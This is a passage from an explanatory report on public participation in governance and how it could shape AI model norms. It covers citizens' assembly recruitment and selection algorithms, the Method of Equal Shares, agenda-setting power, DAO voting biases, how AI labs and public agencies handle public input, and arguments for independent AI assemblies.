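Each payment in that study was worth only about $3, so leaders had little reason to cheat. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), by several of the same researchers, included an experiment with much larger benefits. Relatives of formal leaders were more likely to receive some of these benefits, but eliminating the favouritism would have raised the programmes' value to society by less than 1 percent.

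Elite capture can therefore be real but small, and it is not always a good reason to take decisions away from local people. But the result may not apply to AI consultations. Indonesian villagers knew one another and could see who received money, whereas chatbot users rarely know who else has commented on the chatbot's rules. A company may also gain far more from a favourable rule than a village leader's relative would from village funds.

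### Preventing a majority from taking the whole budget

A majority can also win the whole budget without breaking any rules. Suppose 1,000 people vote on how to spend $100,000, and there are ten proposed projects that cost $20,000 each. All 600 voters in the north of the city support the five projects there, and all 400 voters in the south support the other five, which are in the south. If the projects with the most votes win, the five northern projects use up the budget and the south gets nothing.

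The Method of Equal Shares, developed by the computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, divides the budget equally among voters before counting begins. Here each voter gets $100. A project can win only if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it, and they split the cost as evenly as possible. When projects cost the same, the method first funds the one that costs each supporter least.

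| Winning project | Cost per supporter | Left for each northern voter | Left for each southern voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First northern project | $33.33 | $66.67 | $100 |
| Second northern project | $33.33 | $33.33 | $100 |
| Third northern project | $33.33 | $0 | $100 |
| First southern project | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Second southern project | $50 | $0 | $0 |

The north gets three projects and the south gets two, in line with their 60 and 40 percent shares of the vote. Nobody has to draw a boundary between the groups beforehand. The method would work the same way if the 400 were cyclists or parents scattered across the city.

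In real votes, groups of voters often have some money left, but not enough for another project. Organisers can then repeat the calculation, raising every voter's imaginary share slightly each time, until the winning projects use as much of the real budget as possible.

Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland both used the method in 2023. Aarau funded 17 projects, but would have funded only 7 if it had chosen those with the most votes. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, report that Aarau and Polish cities are increasingly using fairer voting methods, with more winning projects and better representation of voters. The number of winners is a crude measure of fairness, though, because 17 cheap projects aren't necessarily better than 7 expensive ones.

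The method is fair only to people who vote. If southerners make up 40 percent of the city but only 10 percent of its voters, they control 10 percent of the money. The method is also vulnerable to fake accounts. Someone who added 1,000 of them to the example would control half the budget.

The method would be harder to apply to model norms. A playground in the south does little harm to people in the north, but a rule for a chatbot usually applies to all its users, including those who voted against the rule. The method would suit choosing which problems a developer should study first, or which optional settings it should build, because each sizeable group could get something it wanted without imposing a rule on the others.

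### Would visible results keep people involved?

Evidence from Porto Alegre suggests that results help sustain participation. Interest returned in the early 1990s when the city began to build, and fell after 2002 when projects stalled. But the city also gave the programme more staff and political support in its early years, so delivery was not the only thing that changed. And some people stopped coming because the city had given them what they wanted.

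Changes to a model's norms are harder to see than public works. A resident who asked for a sewer knows whether it was built, but someone who asked a developer to change a rule about medical advice may never be able to tell whether the rule changed, because the model's answers vary from one conversation to the next and may also change for reasons unrelated to the request.

A developer could show participants how the model answered the same questions before and after a change, but it could also choose the examples that made the change look most successful. Independent testers could choose the questions instead. In Olken's road experiment, outside audits reduced missing spending more than inviting extra villagers to meetings did. Checking a model takes more expertise than checking a road.

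## Do citizens' assemblies chosen by lot escape the active few?

Porto Alegre's budget councillors kept their influence by abolishing their own term limits. Members of a citizens' assembly can rarely extend their influence this way, because a lottery usually picks them for only one assembly. But organisers can draw only from people who volunteer, often fewer than one in twenty of those invited. Some members also say much more than others in discussion.

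### From a letter to a seat

Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, then hold a lottery among those who volunteer. Climate Assembly UK, which advised six House of Commons committees in 2020 on reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions, began with letters to 30,000 households. Four-fifths of the addresses came from a random draw across the country, and the rest from the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Anyone aged 16 or over in the household could volunteer, except politicians, parliamentary staff and paid employees of political parties, a rule that excluded some of the most politically active people before the lottery.

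According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, 1,748 people volunteered, equal to 5.8 percent of the letters sent. The usual range for British assemblies is 3 to 7 percent. But each letter invited a whole household, and British households have about two members aged 16 or over on average. The letters therefore invited nearly 60,000 people, of whom about 3 percent volunteered.

Jacquet reports in *Preferences for Deliberative Democracy* that fewer than 3 percent of the people drawn at random for two Belgian assemblies, the G1000 and the G100, agreed to attend. About 30 percent of those who had confirmed a place at the G1000 did not turn up, which left 704 participants.

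For Climate Assembly UK, a computer chose 110 of the volunteers so that the group resembled the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. 108 of them came to the first weekend. People with higher qualifications made up 27 percent of the population and 30 percent of the members. *Evaluation of CAUK* concludes that the people who usually participate most, such as older and better-educated people, did not dominate the assembly.

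The quota on climate concern was important because people who worry about the climate are presumably keener to spend six weekends discussing it. In a poll, 14 percent of the public were "not very" or "not at all" concerned. The organisers chose a slightly higher proportion of these people in case some dropped out, and they made up 18 percent of the members. Even so, only three members were "not at all" concerned, when a proportionate number would have been five or six.

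Recruitment depends on what lists of people exist. The UK has no register of residents, so Parliament used postal addresses. German organisers first draw a sample of municipalities and then invite residents of those places. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes 42 separate draws, one for each combination of federal state and size of municipality. An AI developer could invite a random sample from its list of account holders, but it would miss everyone who doesn't use its products and might invite some people twice.

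### Sharing the chances among volunteers

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten needs five graduates and five others. Each graduate has a 5 in 80 chance (about 6 percent), while everyone else has a 5 in 20 chance (25 percent). No method can make these chances equal without breaking the quota.

With several quotas at once, each person's chance depends on their combination of traits. Older software chose members one at a time, at random from those who seemed unlikely to make the remaining quotas impossible to meet. It usually found a valid panel, but it did not control how likely each volunteer was to be on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed a method called LEXIMIN that does. It works in two steps:

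1. The software finds a set of panels that all meet the quotas, and gives each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
2. It draws one panel at random, using those probabilities.

The researchers compared the two methods on the volunteers for ten real panels. For one panel, the organisers needed 30 members from 321 volunteers, so an equal lottery would have given each person a 9.3 percent chance. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 4.7 percent. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 percent of the equal-lottery chance. For a typical panel, nearly half of the volunteers had a lower chance under the older method than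 anyone had under LEXIMIN.

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used the LEXIMIN algorithm to select more than 40 panels. But LEXIMIN distributes chances of selection only among people who volunteered, so anyone who ignored the invitation letter cannot be chosen.

### What quotas miss

Suppose half the public trusts institutions and half doesn't. If 6 percent of trusting people accept an invitation but only 2 percent of the others do, 10,000 invitations produce 300 trusting volunteers and 100 distrustful ones, so the pool is 75 percent trusting. Sending 20,000 invitations would double the number of volunteers without changing that percentage.

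Quotas on other traits may barely help, even if those traits are related to trust. Suppose half the public are graduates, and 60 percent of graduates trust institutions, compared with 40 percent of everyone else.

| Group | People invited | Trusting volunteers | Distrustful volunteers | Trusting share of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 5,000 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Others | 5,000 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
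| Everyone | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

Graduates make up 55 percent of this pool. If the organiser corrects that by choosing 50 graduates and 50 others, about 74 of the 100 members will trust institutions, compared with 75 without the correction. The panel then matches the public on education but still heavily over-represents people who trust institutions.

This could change the panel's conclusions. Suppose 70 percent of trusting people and 30 percent of the others would let an AI developer decide by itself when a chatbot may give medical advice. The public would be evenly split on the question, but about 60 percent of the panel would start out in favour.

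*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a different method, which estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, then gives better odds of selection to the kinds of people who rarely accept. The researchers made these estimates by combining data on a real panel with a survey of the general population. In the trust example, an organiser who had asked only about education would estimate acceptance rates of 4.4 percent for graduates and 3.6 percent for others, and would miss the threefold difference between trusting and distrustful people.

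The organiser could instead ask volunteers whether they trust institutions and set quotas based on their answers, as Climate Assembly UK did for climate concern. This requires a reliable survey of what share of the population is distrustful. It also gives some volunteers a reason to lie. If 50 places go to the 100 distrustful volunteers and 50 to the 300 trusting ones, a trusting person who claims to be distrustful raises their chance of selection from one in six to about one in two. And the distrustful people who volunteer may be less distrustful than those who threw the letter away.

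Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, so attitude to AI is an obvious quota to consider for panels about model norms. Organisers can't set quotas for everything, because each added quota reduces the number of possible panels that meet them all. The ten panels that Flanigan and colleagues used to test LEXIMIN had quotas in four to eight categories.

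### Why people decline

Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, interviewed 34 people who had declined invitations to three Belgian assemblies to find out why. The right-hand column of the table lists possible responses to their reasons. The interviews did not test these responses.

| Reason for declining | What an organiser could try |
|---|---|
| Concentrating on private life | Shorter sessions, though some people will never be interested |
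| Feeling unqualified to discuss politics | Explaining that members need no expertise and will hear evidence first |
| Avoiding public meetings | Small groups, or taking part from home |
| Having other commitments | A choice of dates, payment and childcare |
| Feeling alienated from politics | An organiser independent of government or the company |
| Expecting the assembly to have no effect | A commitment to answer each recommendation |

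Payment makes up for the time and money people spend taking part, but it doesn't address the doubts of those who expect the assembly to have no effect. The interviews can't show how common each reason for refusing is, and people who refuse an assembly but agree to an interview may be less withdrawn than those who refuse both.

In *Who Wants To Deliberate* (2010), Neblo, Esterling and colleagues asked large representative samples of Americans whether they would be willing to deliberate, and observed how people responded to a real invitation to a discussion with their member of Congress. They found that willingness was much more widespread than expected, and that the people most interested were those less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. For them, deliberation was partly an alternative to "politics as usual". These findings challenged John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's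 argument in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans dislike politics and don't want a larger part in it.

These findings are compatible. Neblo and colleagues compared groups of Americans with one another, and a group can be more interested than average even if most of its members would decline a particular event. The invitations also differed. A member of Congress has some power to act on what people say, but the private citizens who organised the G1000 could not promise that. Finally, people who dislike party politics because they are tired of politicians arguing may welcome a calm discussion, while those who distrust every institution may assume that the assembly is rigged too.

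People who accept may also become less like those who declined. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* warns that assemblies may create "new deliberative elites", whose members are chosen at random but differ from everyone else because they have taken the time to deliberate. This is partly the purpose of an assembly, since members are supposed to learn. But their final vote therefore shows what they think after hearing the evidence, which may not be what the public thinks now.

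### Payment, childcare and home visits

Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 per weekend and covered their travel, meals, accommodation and childcare, as well as the cost of bringing a carer. Members could take the £150 as shopping vouchers if cash might affect their welfare benefits. Anyone could waive the payment, but nobody did.

Weekend attendance never fell below 103 of the 108 members, even after the pandemic forced the second half of the assembly online. Everyone received the same support, so the attendance figures can't show which part of it mattered. Several people had also withdrawn before the first weekend and been replaced from a reserve list, so the 108 had already shown some commitment.

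Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 covered expenses but paid no fee, and it repeatedly had to recruit replacements. This fits the idea that payment keeps people coming, but the Irish assembly also ran for about 18 months, compared with less than four months in the UK. Offering different amounts to randomly chosen households would be a much better test, and would show whether payment changes who volunteers as well as how many do.

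Home visits can reach people who don't open official letters. In the trust example, if visits raised acceptance among distrustful people from 2 to 4 percent and didn't change it among the rest, the trusting share of the pool would fall from 75 to 60 percent. But the organiser wouldn't know which of the 9,600 people who hadn't volunteered were distrustful, so it would have to visit a random sample of them, which would cost much more than sending another letter.

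Recruiters who visit homes also have more discretion than a computer choosing addresses. The Irish assembly used a polling company whose staff were supposed to recruit members by knocking on doors. In early 2018, it emerged that one recruiter had instead signed up seven replacement members by telephone, through friends and family. The assembly removed the seven members. The recruiter had undermined the lottery by finding an easier way to fill the places, which required no political motive.

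Dropout during an assembly can undo the balance the quotas created. Climate Assembly UK prepared for this by choosing a few extra people from very small groups and from groups whose members were more likely to leave. When one member withdrew after the first weekend, the organisers found a replacement, who could catch up by watching recordings. Replacing members gets harder as an assembly goes on.

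Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, propose choosing replacements in advance. Their method uses records of earlier panels to estimate how likely each member is to leave, then picks the alternates that should keep the panel closest to its quotas on average. Like the quotas, it works only for traits that the organiser has measured.

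### Who speaks at the table?

Each member of an assembly usually has one vote, but some speak much more than others. Suppose one person at a table of ten speaks for 40 percent of the time and the other nine share the rest equally. Measured by speaking time, the effective number of deciders is five.

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested how a group's gender make-up and decision rule affect who speaks. They had 94 groups of five people discuss how to distribute income. They varied the number of women in each group, and told some groups to decide by majority and others to reach unanimity.

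Women spoke less than men in most mixed groups. The gap disappeared under majority rule when there were many women, and under unanimity when there were few women. This is probably because three men who agree can ignore two women when a majority is enough, but need to persuade them when everyone must agree. Unanimity also strengthens a man who is outnumbered by women, so it doesn't help women in every group.

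Balancing a whole assembly is therefore not enough. If half the members are women and organisers seat people at random in groups of eight, women will be outnumbered at about 36 percent of the tables. Climate Assembly UK instead used seating plans that mixed people according to all seven of its recruitment criteria, and it changed the plans each day that members met in person.

Mixing can isolate members of smaller groups. The assembly had 18 members from ethnic minorities. Spread evenly over 14 tables, they would have been alone at ten and in pairs at the other four. Every table would have included someone from a minority, but most of those members would have had no one from a similar background to support them. The experiment on gender can't show whether this would make them speak less. An organiser could let these members meet separately for part of the time, then return to mixed tables.

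Facilitators can also reduce inequality by inviting quiet members to speak and stopping interruptions. Climate Assembly UK had a professional facilitator at every table, and members wrote their own guidelines for conversation, such as making sure everyone could participate. The groups of five in the experiment ran their own discussions, so the gap between men and women may be smaller in a well-run assembly, although equal speaking time doesn't guarantee that others listen.

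A facilitator who writes up the discussion also gains influence by deciding which remarks to keep, and so does software that does the same job. *台灣民主基金會舉辦「AI審議」論壇 嘗試以人工智慧代理人擔任桌長* (王, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an AI agent moderated a citizens' group in Taiwan discussing phone use in schools. The agent had to chair the meeting fairly and summarise where people agreed and disagreed.

### Taiwan's alignment assembly

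Taiwan's best-known assembly on AI was held on 23 March 2024, when fraudulent advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities were spreading online. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, commissioned it to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect people from false information. Unlike Climate Assembly UK, it lasted one afternoon and was entirely online. Liu (2024) gives the recruitment figures in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

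| Stage | People or messages | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages to random mobile numbers | 200,000 | 100% |
| Valid replies | 1,760 | 0.88% |
| Took part | 447 | 0.22% |
| Stayed throughout and completed both surveys | 436 | 0.22% |

The response rate was less than a sixth of Climate Assembly UK's, although some of the randomly generated numbers may not have been in use. People may also have mistaken the unexpected text message for a scam. If so, those most worried about online fraud may have been among the least likely to reply to an invitation to discuss it.

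In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang describes the participants as 447 everyday Taiwanese who mirrored the population in age, education, region and occupation. But according to Liu, 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of digital practitioners. At about ten people per group, that would be roughly 120 practitioners, more than a quarter of the assembly. The other 32 groups may have mirrored the population, but the assembly as a whole probably didn't mirror it by occupation. Seating the practitioners separately did at least keep them from dominating the other groups' discussions.

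Liu and Tang also differ in how they describe the way ideas moved forward. Liu describes a deliberative poll, like Meta's forums, in which participants considered policy proposals prepared for four topics. Tang says that people had sent in ideas in response to the text messages, and that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. Both descriptions could be accurate if the organisers used the replies to write the proposals.

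Requiring a whole table to agree makes it hard for one confident speaker to push an idea through, but it also gives every member a veto. If 90 percent of the public would accept an idea and nobody changes their mind during the discussion, the chance that all nine other people at a table accept it is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. For an idea that 80 percent would accept, the chance is about 13 percent. The ideas that survive will tend to be ones that few people strongly dislike, which makes it less surprising that, according to Tang, more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it.

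Liu reports that 89 percent of participants wanted large platforms to use new technology to check whether content was AI-generated. This was 2.6 percentage points, or about 11 people, more than before the discussion. On this question, surveying the same volunteers without discussion would have given almost the same answer. But participants got better at answering factual questions, and they came to see the issues as more complex than they had expected.

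Tang discussed the wider use of assemblies with Frazier (2026) in an October 2026 interview, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Frazier opens by arguing that polls can give only a broad indication of how the public would judge different proposals to regulate AI. An assembly should add most when people haven't yet thought about the difficult choices. If nearly everyone already agrees, as they did about detecting AI-generated content, a well-designed poll of a random sample would be cheaper and might reach a wider range of people.

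### Other assemblies on AI

Other assemblies on digital questions have been smaller. The European Commission brought together about 140 people in 2023 to discuss virtual worlds and reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI. Even a perfect lottery for 60 places can miss the public's view on an evenly divided question by about 13 percentage points, so a close vote in such a small assembly is weak evidence of what the majority in the country thinks.

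Campaigners want assemblies to have a larger role. Citizens' Track on AI is calling for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation as part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

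A worldwide lottery is difficult because no list covers everyone. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis instead used population data to choose 100 places at random. Local organisations then approached people near each place, and a second lottery selected 100 members from those who were willing. This method can reach people who have no postal address or internet connection. But it relies on recruiters in all 100 places to approach people fairly, and the Irish case shows how easily one recruiter can take a shortcut.

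## Who sets the agenda, and what becomes of the recommendations?

A lottery selects an assembly's members, but the organiser usually decides what they discuss. The organiser also chooses the experts, supplies the briefing, helps draft the proposals and decides which to adopt. At each step it can steer even a perfectly representative group.

### How to steer a representative group

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power someone gains by writing the only proposal on the ballot. In a hypothetical panel, 101 members disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions. Their preferred levels of caution are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100, as in the wider public, and each member votes for whichever option is closer to their own view. The current rule is at 10, and the organiser wants 90.

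If members could put forward their own options, a rule at 50 would beat any other. But the organiser lets them choose only between the current rule and a new one at 85. Everyone whose preferred level is 48 or higher votes for the new rule, which passes by 53 votes to 48. The members vote sincerely and nobody rigs the count, yet the result is much closer to the organiser's view than to the typical member's.

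Briefings are harder to get right. People can't judge technical rules without some background, and the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, argues that Anthropic's 2023 exercise gave participants too little, citing statements they produced such as "AI should be more convenient". But whoever supplies the background can slant it, for example by describing the dangers of medical advice from a chatbot but not the harm of withholding it from people who can't see a doctor. Inviting experts who disagree with one another helps, though someone still has to choose them.

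AI companies already set part of the agenda, for example through OpenAI's preselected prompts and Anthropic's seed statements. Three well-known assemblies divided control of the agenda differently.

| | France, 2019–20 | Ireland, 2016–18 | East Belgium, since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | The government | Parliament | A council of citizens chosen by lot |
| Who ran the sessions | A governance committee | A judge and a temporary secretariat | The citizens' council and a permanent secretariat |
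| Who drafted the proposals | Members, with legal experts | The chair's team wrote ballot papers for members to vote on | Members, with facilitators |
| Who decided what to adopt | The president, ministers and parliament | Parliament, the government and then voters | Parliament and ministers |

### France's promise of no filter

President Emmanuel Macron announced a convention of 150 citizens in April 2019, after months of protests that had begun over a fuel tax. In a presentation file, the Citizens' Convention on Climate (2020) gave its question as how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent between 1990 and 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The target was already fixed, so members could choose only how to meet it.

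Macron promised that the convention's proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) argues that this promise shaped the whole convention. The organisers brought in experts in public law to make the proposals legally robust, and helped members act as spokespeople. The convention had nearly ten times the budget of Climate Assembly UK, which only advised parliamentary committees.

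Legal help makes a proposal harder to dismiss later, but it also gives the lawyers influence. A member without legal training can hardly argue with an expert who says an idea would be unconstitutional. *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), based on direct observation of the debates, describes sustained contact between members and the steering board, heavy input from technical and legal experts, and an emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent.

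The organisers divided members among five themes, so only about 30 people worked on each one in depth. The whole convention then voted on most of the measures in bundles. Bundling can produce large majorities for measures that would fail alone. If three measures each have the strong support of a different third of the members and the mild opposition of everyone else, all three lose separate votes by two to one. They can pass unanimously as a bundle, because every member gets something they badly want. The convention approved 149 measures, but the votes don't show how many had majority support individually.

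### What became of the 149 proposals?

Macron rejected three proposals and promised to forward the other 146. *Policy impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, a briefing published by the London School of Economics, concludes that the convention had more effect than people generally assume, but Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, says the outcome fell far short of expectations.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
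|---|---|---|---|
| London School of Economics | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Carbone 4 | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |

Carbone 4's verdict is more negative, but it counts a smaller share of the proposals as outright failures. The two counts differ mainly in how much a proposal can change and still count as adopted. The members wanted to make ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a serious crime, but the government created a lesser offence, which an analyst could reasonably call partial adoption. The members gave the government's response 2.7 out of 10, according to Natura Sciences.

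A delayed recommendation can also be counted as adopted. The members wanted products to carry labels showing their environmental impact. According to a comparison published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the government's bill made the rollout depend on an assessment of trials, but it was unclear which trials. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the government counted as wholly or partly done but had left out of the 2021 budget bill. Réseau Action Climat, an alliance of environmental groups, wanted the proposals enacted, so it had reason to count strictly.

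Even the strictest count may overstate the convention's influence. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, Élisabeth Borne, then a minister, said that many of the proposals matched measures the government had already taken. The government might well have adopted those without the convention. The London School of Economics briefing also found that the government favoured proposals based on incentives over those based on regulation. A better measure of influence would compare the final laws with the government's plans before the convention met. For AI, that would mean asking a developer to publish its intended changes before it consults anyone.

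### Ireland's question from parliament

The Irish parliament gave its assembly of 99 citizens five topics in 2016, including the country's constitutional ban on abortion. It also required the government to respond to each recommendation. In April 2017, 87 percent of the members who voted opposed keeping the ban as it stood, and 64 percent supported allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and in May 2018 the government held a referendum in which about 66 percent of voters supported removing the ban.

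Parliament's control of the agenda did not prevent a major change here, perhaps because many politicians wanted help with abortion, an issue they had long avoided. The same assembly's reports on how to run referendums and whether parliaments should have fixed terms led to very little. The members, chair and secretariat were largely the same for every topic, so differences in organisation can't fully explain the contrast. But the assembly spent five weekends on abortion and only one on each of the other two topics, and far more people outside it were campaigning on abortion.

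The referendum also let people outside the assembly reject its conclusions. A developer has no equivalent unless it asks a much wider group to approve the final text.

### East Belgium's citizens' council

In 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, took the choice of topics away from politicians. A permanent council of 24 citizens now chooses them, though politicians and any resident who collects 100 signatures can make suggestions. For each topic, the council convenes a separate assembly of up to 50 people and tracks what happens to its recommendations. The parliament must discuss the recommendations with assembly members and give reasons for any it rejects.

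Council members serve for 18 months, so it is hard for them to entrench themselves as Porto Alegre's budget councillors did. But the secretariat stays, and new members depend on its staff to explain how the council works, which suggestions fall within the region's powers and what earlier assemblies covered. Staff can therefore narrow the agenda unintentionally by describing some topics as impractical. Publishing every suggestion with the reason for dropping it would let outsiders check whether this had happened.

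After the first council, new members are chosen by lot from former assembly members. They are experienced but have volunteered twice, so the council is probably less representative of the region than the assemblies are. The region is so small that many residents know a politician personally, which may do as much as the formal rules to make the parliament respond.

### The proposer's advantage in DAO votes

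DAOs have no government or management to set the agenda, but whoever writes a proposal also writes the options and decides their order. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals, with about 51 million votes, on the voting site Snapshot between 2020 and 2023. For each of three features, they estimated how much larger an option's share of the voting power was when it had that feature, holding the others constant.

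| Feature of the option | Extra share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The proposal's author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approved the proposal | 27.1 points |
| It came first in the list instead of second | 7.7 points |

Authors' own tokens explain only part of the advantage their choices had. In proposals where both the author and others voted, removing the author's tokens reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points. Order mattered most in combination with the author's choice. Among the other voters, that choice had an advantage of 42.4 points when it came first and 17.6 points when it didn't.

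Snapshot normally shows the author's vote and the running total, so people may follow the author's lead. The author voted first in 54 percent of proposals with at least ten voters, which makes it less likely that authors were merely joining the winning side. But they may have known from earlier discussions which option people preferred, or dropped unpopular ideas before the vote, so the study can't show how many votes changed because of the author's choice. The advantage was roughly half as large in the biggest financial DAOs, where voters have more reason to study a proposal for themselves.

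Balietti and colleagues recommend reporting the author's own votes separately, randomising the order of options and, where people might copy one another, hiding the totals until voting ends. A developer could also test its own influence by telling a random half of participants which option it prefers and comparing their answers with those of the other half. A large difference would suggest that the consultation was partly measuring trust in the developer.

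### Inside the labs

Staff of AI companies described how public input is filtered internally, where outsiders can't see it. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine industry practitioners and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic began their public consultations. They found that participation gave the public no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

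A single anonymous remark doesn't establish how often this happened, but the practice matters because chance alone can produce a favourable result. If the public is evenly divided, about one in nine random panels of 1,000 people will show at least 52 percent in favour. A company that ran five such panels would have a 44 percent chance of getting at least one result like that, and it could publish only that one. Announcing every consultation before it starts would make selective publication much harder.

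Groves and colleagues also found that nobody was clearly responsible for participation, that companies tended to consult experts instead of ordinary people, and that companies saw little benefit in publishing what they learned. Many interviewees already had an interest in the subject, so practice elsewhere in the industry may have been weaker. Developers have published much more since then, and these interviews can't show how they treat public input now.

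Researchers kept similar control over the agenda in their own projects. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 published projects that had involved people in designing an AI system.

| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
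| Participants helped shape the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say over the model itself | 8 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

The last figure results partly from how the researchers searched. They looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have produced such a paper. Still, only one project in ten let people influence the system's purpose, even though every project claimed to be participatory. The researchers interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects, and several said that deadlines, budgets and managers' targets had forced them to scale back their plans.

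### How agencies turn objections into records

Public agencies have to keep records of consultation, but the records can make participation look more influential than it was. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about AI and surveillance in three parts of the United States. They argue that agencies decide in advance which kinds of input to record, such as attendance, comments on privacy or suggested improvements. An objection to using the system at all fits none of these categories, so it isn't recorded. They call this the "legibility trap".

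Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software since 2016 to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county says it made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. But the outside participants named in an evaluation were mainly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows that the families whose data the software uses took part, or that the county considered the objection to treating poverty as a sign of risk, which affected families had raised in separate research.

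Opponents of police facial recognition in Detroit got a hearing. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without consulting the public or getting the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it. One councillor replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. An ordinance in 2021 required public hearings and a council vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, but it made an exception for emergencies and let the police define them.

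After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena attribute her exhaustion to a lack of response and distinguish it from the ordinary tiredness of organising. If they are right, holding fewer meetings would not have helped.

The Detroit evidence is limited because the researchers relied on a local radio station's report of the council meeting, which can't show what the council's own records included or left out. Councillors may also have understood Petty's objection and disagreed with it. The record of a consultation should make it possible to tell whether an objection was outvoted or ignored.

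### Why Oakland partly differed

In Oakland, California, campaigners won legal powers before the city considered any particular purchase. A citizens' privacy commission reviews each new surveillance technology, and the police can't acquire it until the city council approves. The council has to consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that set Oakland apart:

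- The law allowed the city to refuse a technology.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the purchase, so opponents did not have to prove harm.
- The police had to report every year on how they used the technology.

The commission still depended on the police for information. Its nine members were volunteers without full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission had requested. The study compares rules and records but doesn't count the purchases the rules prevented, so it is better evidence of who had authority than of how much surveillance changed.

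The commission can't veto a purchase, but its advice has force because the elected council has to consider it before voting. *Beyond the Façade* (van Geuns, 2025) argues that AI oversight boards should have their own veto. That would make them harder to ignore but also more valuable targets for capture.

### Should an AI assembly be independent?

Landemore and Audrey Tang argued in September 2026 that an assembly on the pace of AI development should be independent of the labs and national governments. They compared the race between labs to a *stag hunt*, a problem from game theory in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if they trust the others to cooperate too.

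In a simple version with invented numbers, a lab gets a payoff of 4 if every lab slows down, 3 if it races whatever the others do, and 0 if it slows down while a rival races. It should slow down only if it is more than 75 percent sure that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is only 66 percent. The lab therefore races, although it would prefer that every lab slow down and thinks each rival is fairly trustworthy.

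Landemore and Tang conclude that labs need a way to reassure one another. Evaluators that a lab brings in to judge it against its own risk limits can't reassure a competitor or a foreign government. They want a witness that every side finds credible. But if a lab would rather race ahead while everyone else slowed down, reassurance would only make racing more attractive, and someone would have to enforce the limits.

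Independence matters for a different reason when the subject is model norms. A developer can change how its chatbot discusses politics without waiting for its rivals, so reassurance matters less, but independence still stops the developer from choosing a convenient question or a flattering set of options. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues more broadly that this work should be left to civil society because AI companies and the universities they increasingly fund are not independent enough to restrain powerful firms. Civil society groups can write strict rules, but they would need a law, a contract or strong public pressure to make a developer follow them.

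### Or should the developer run it?

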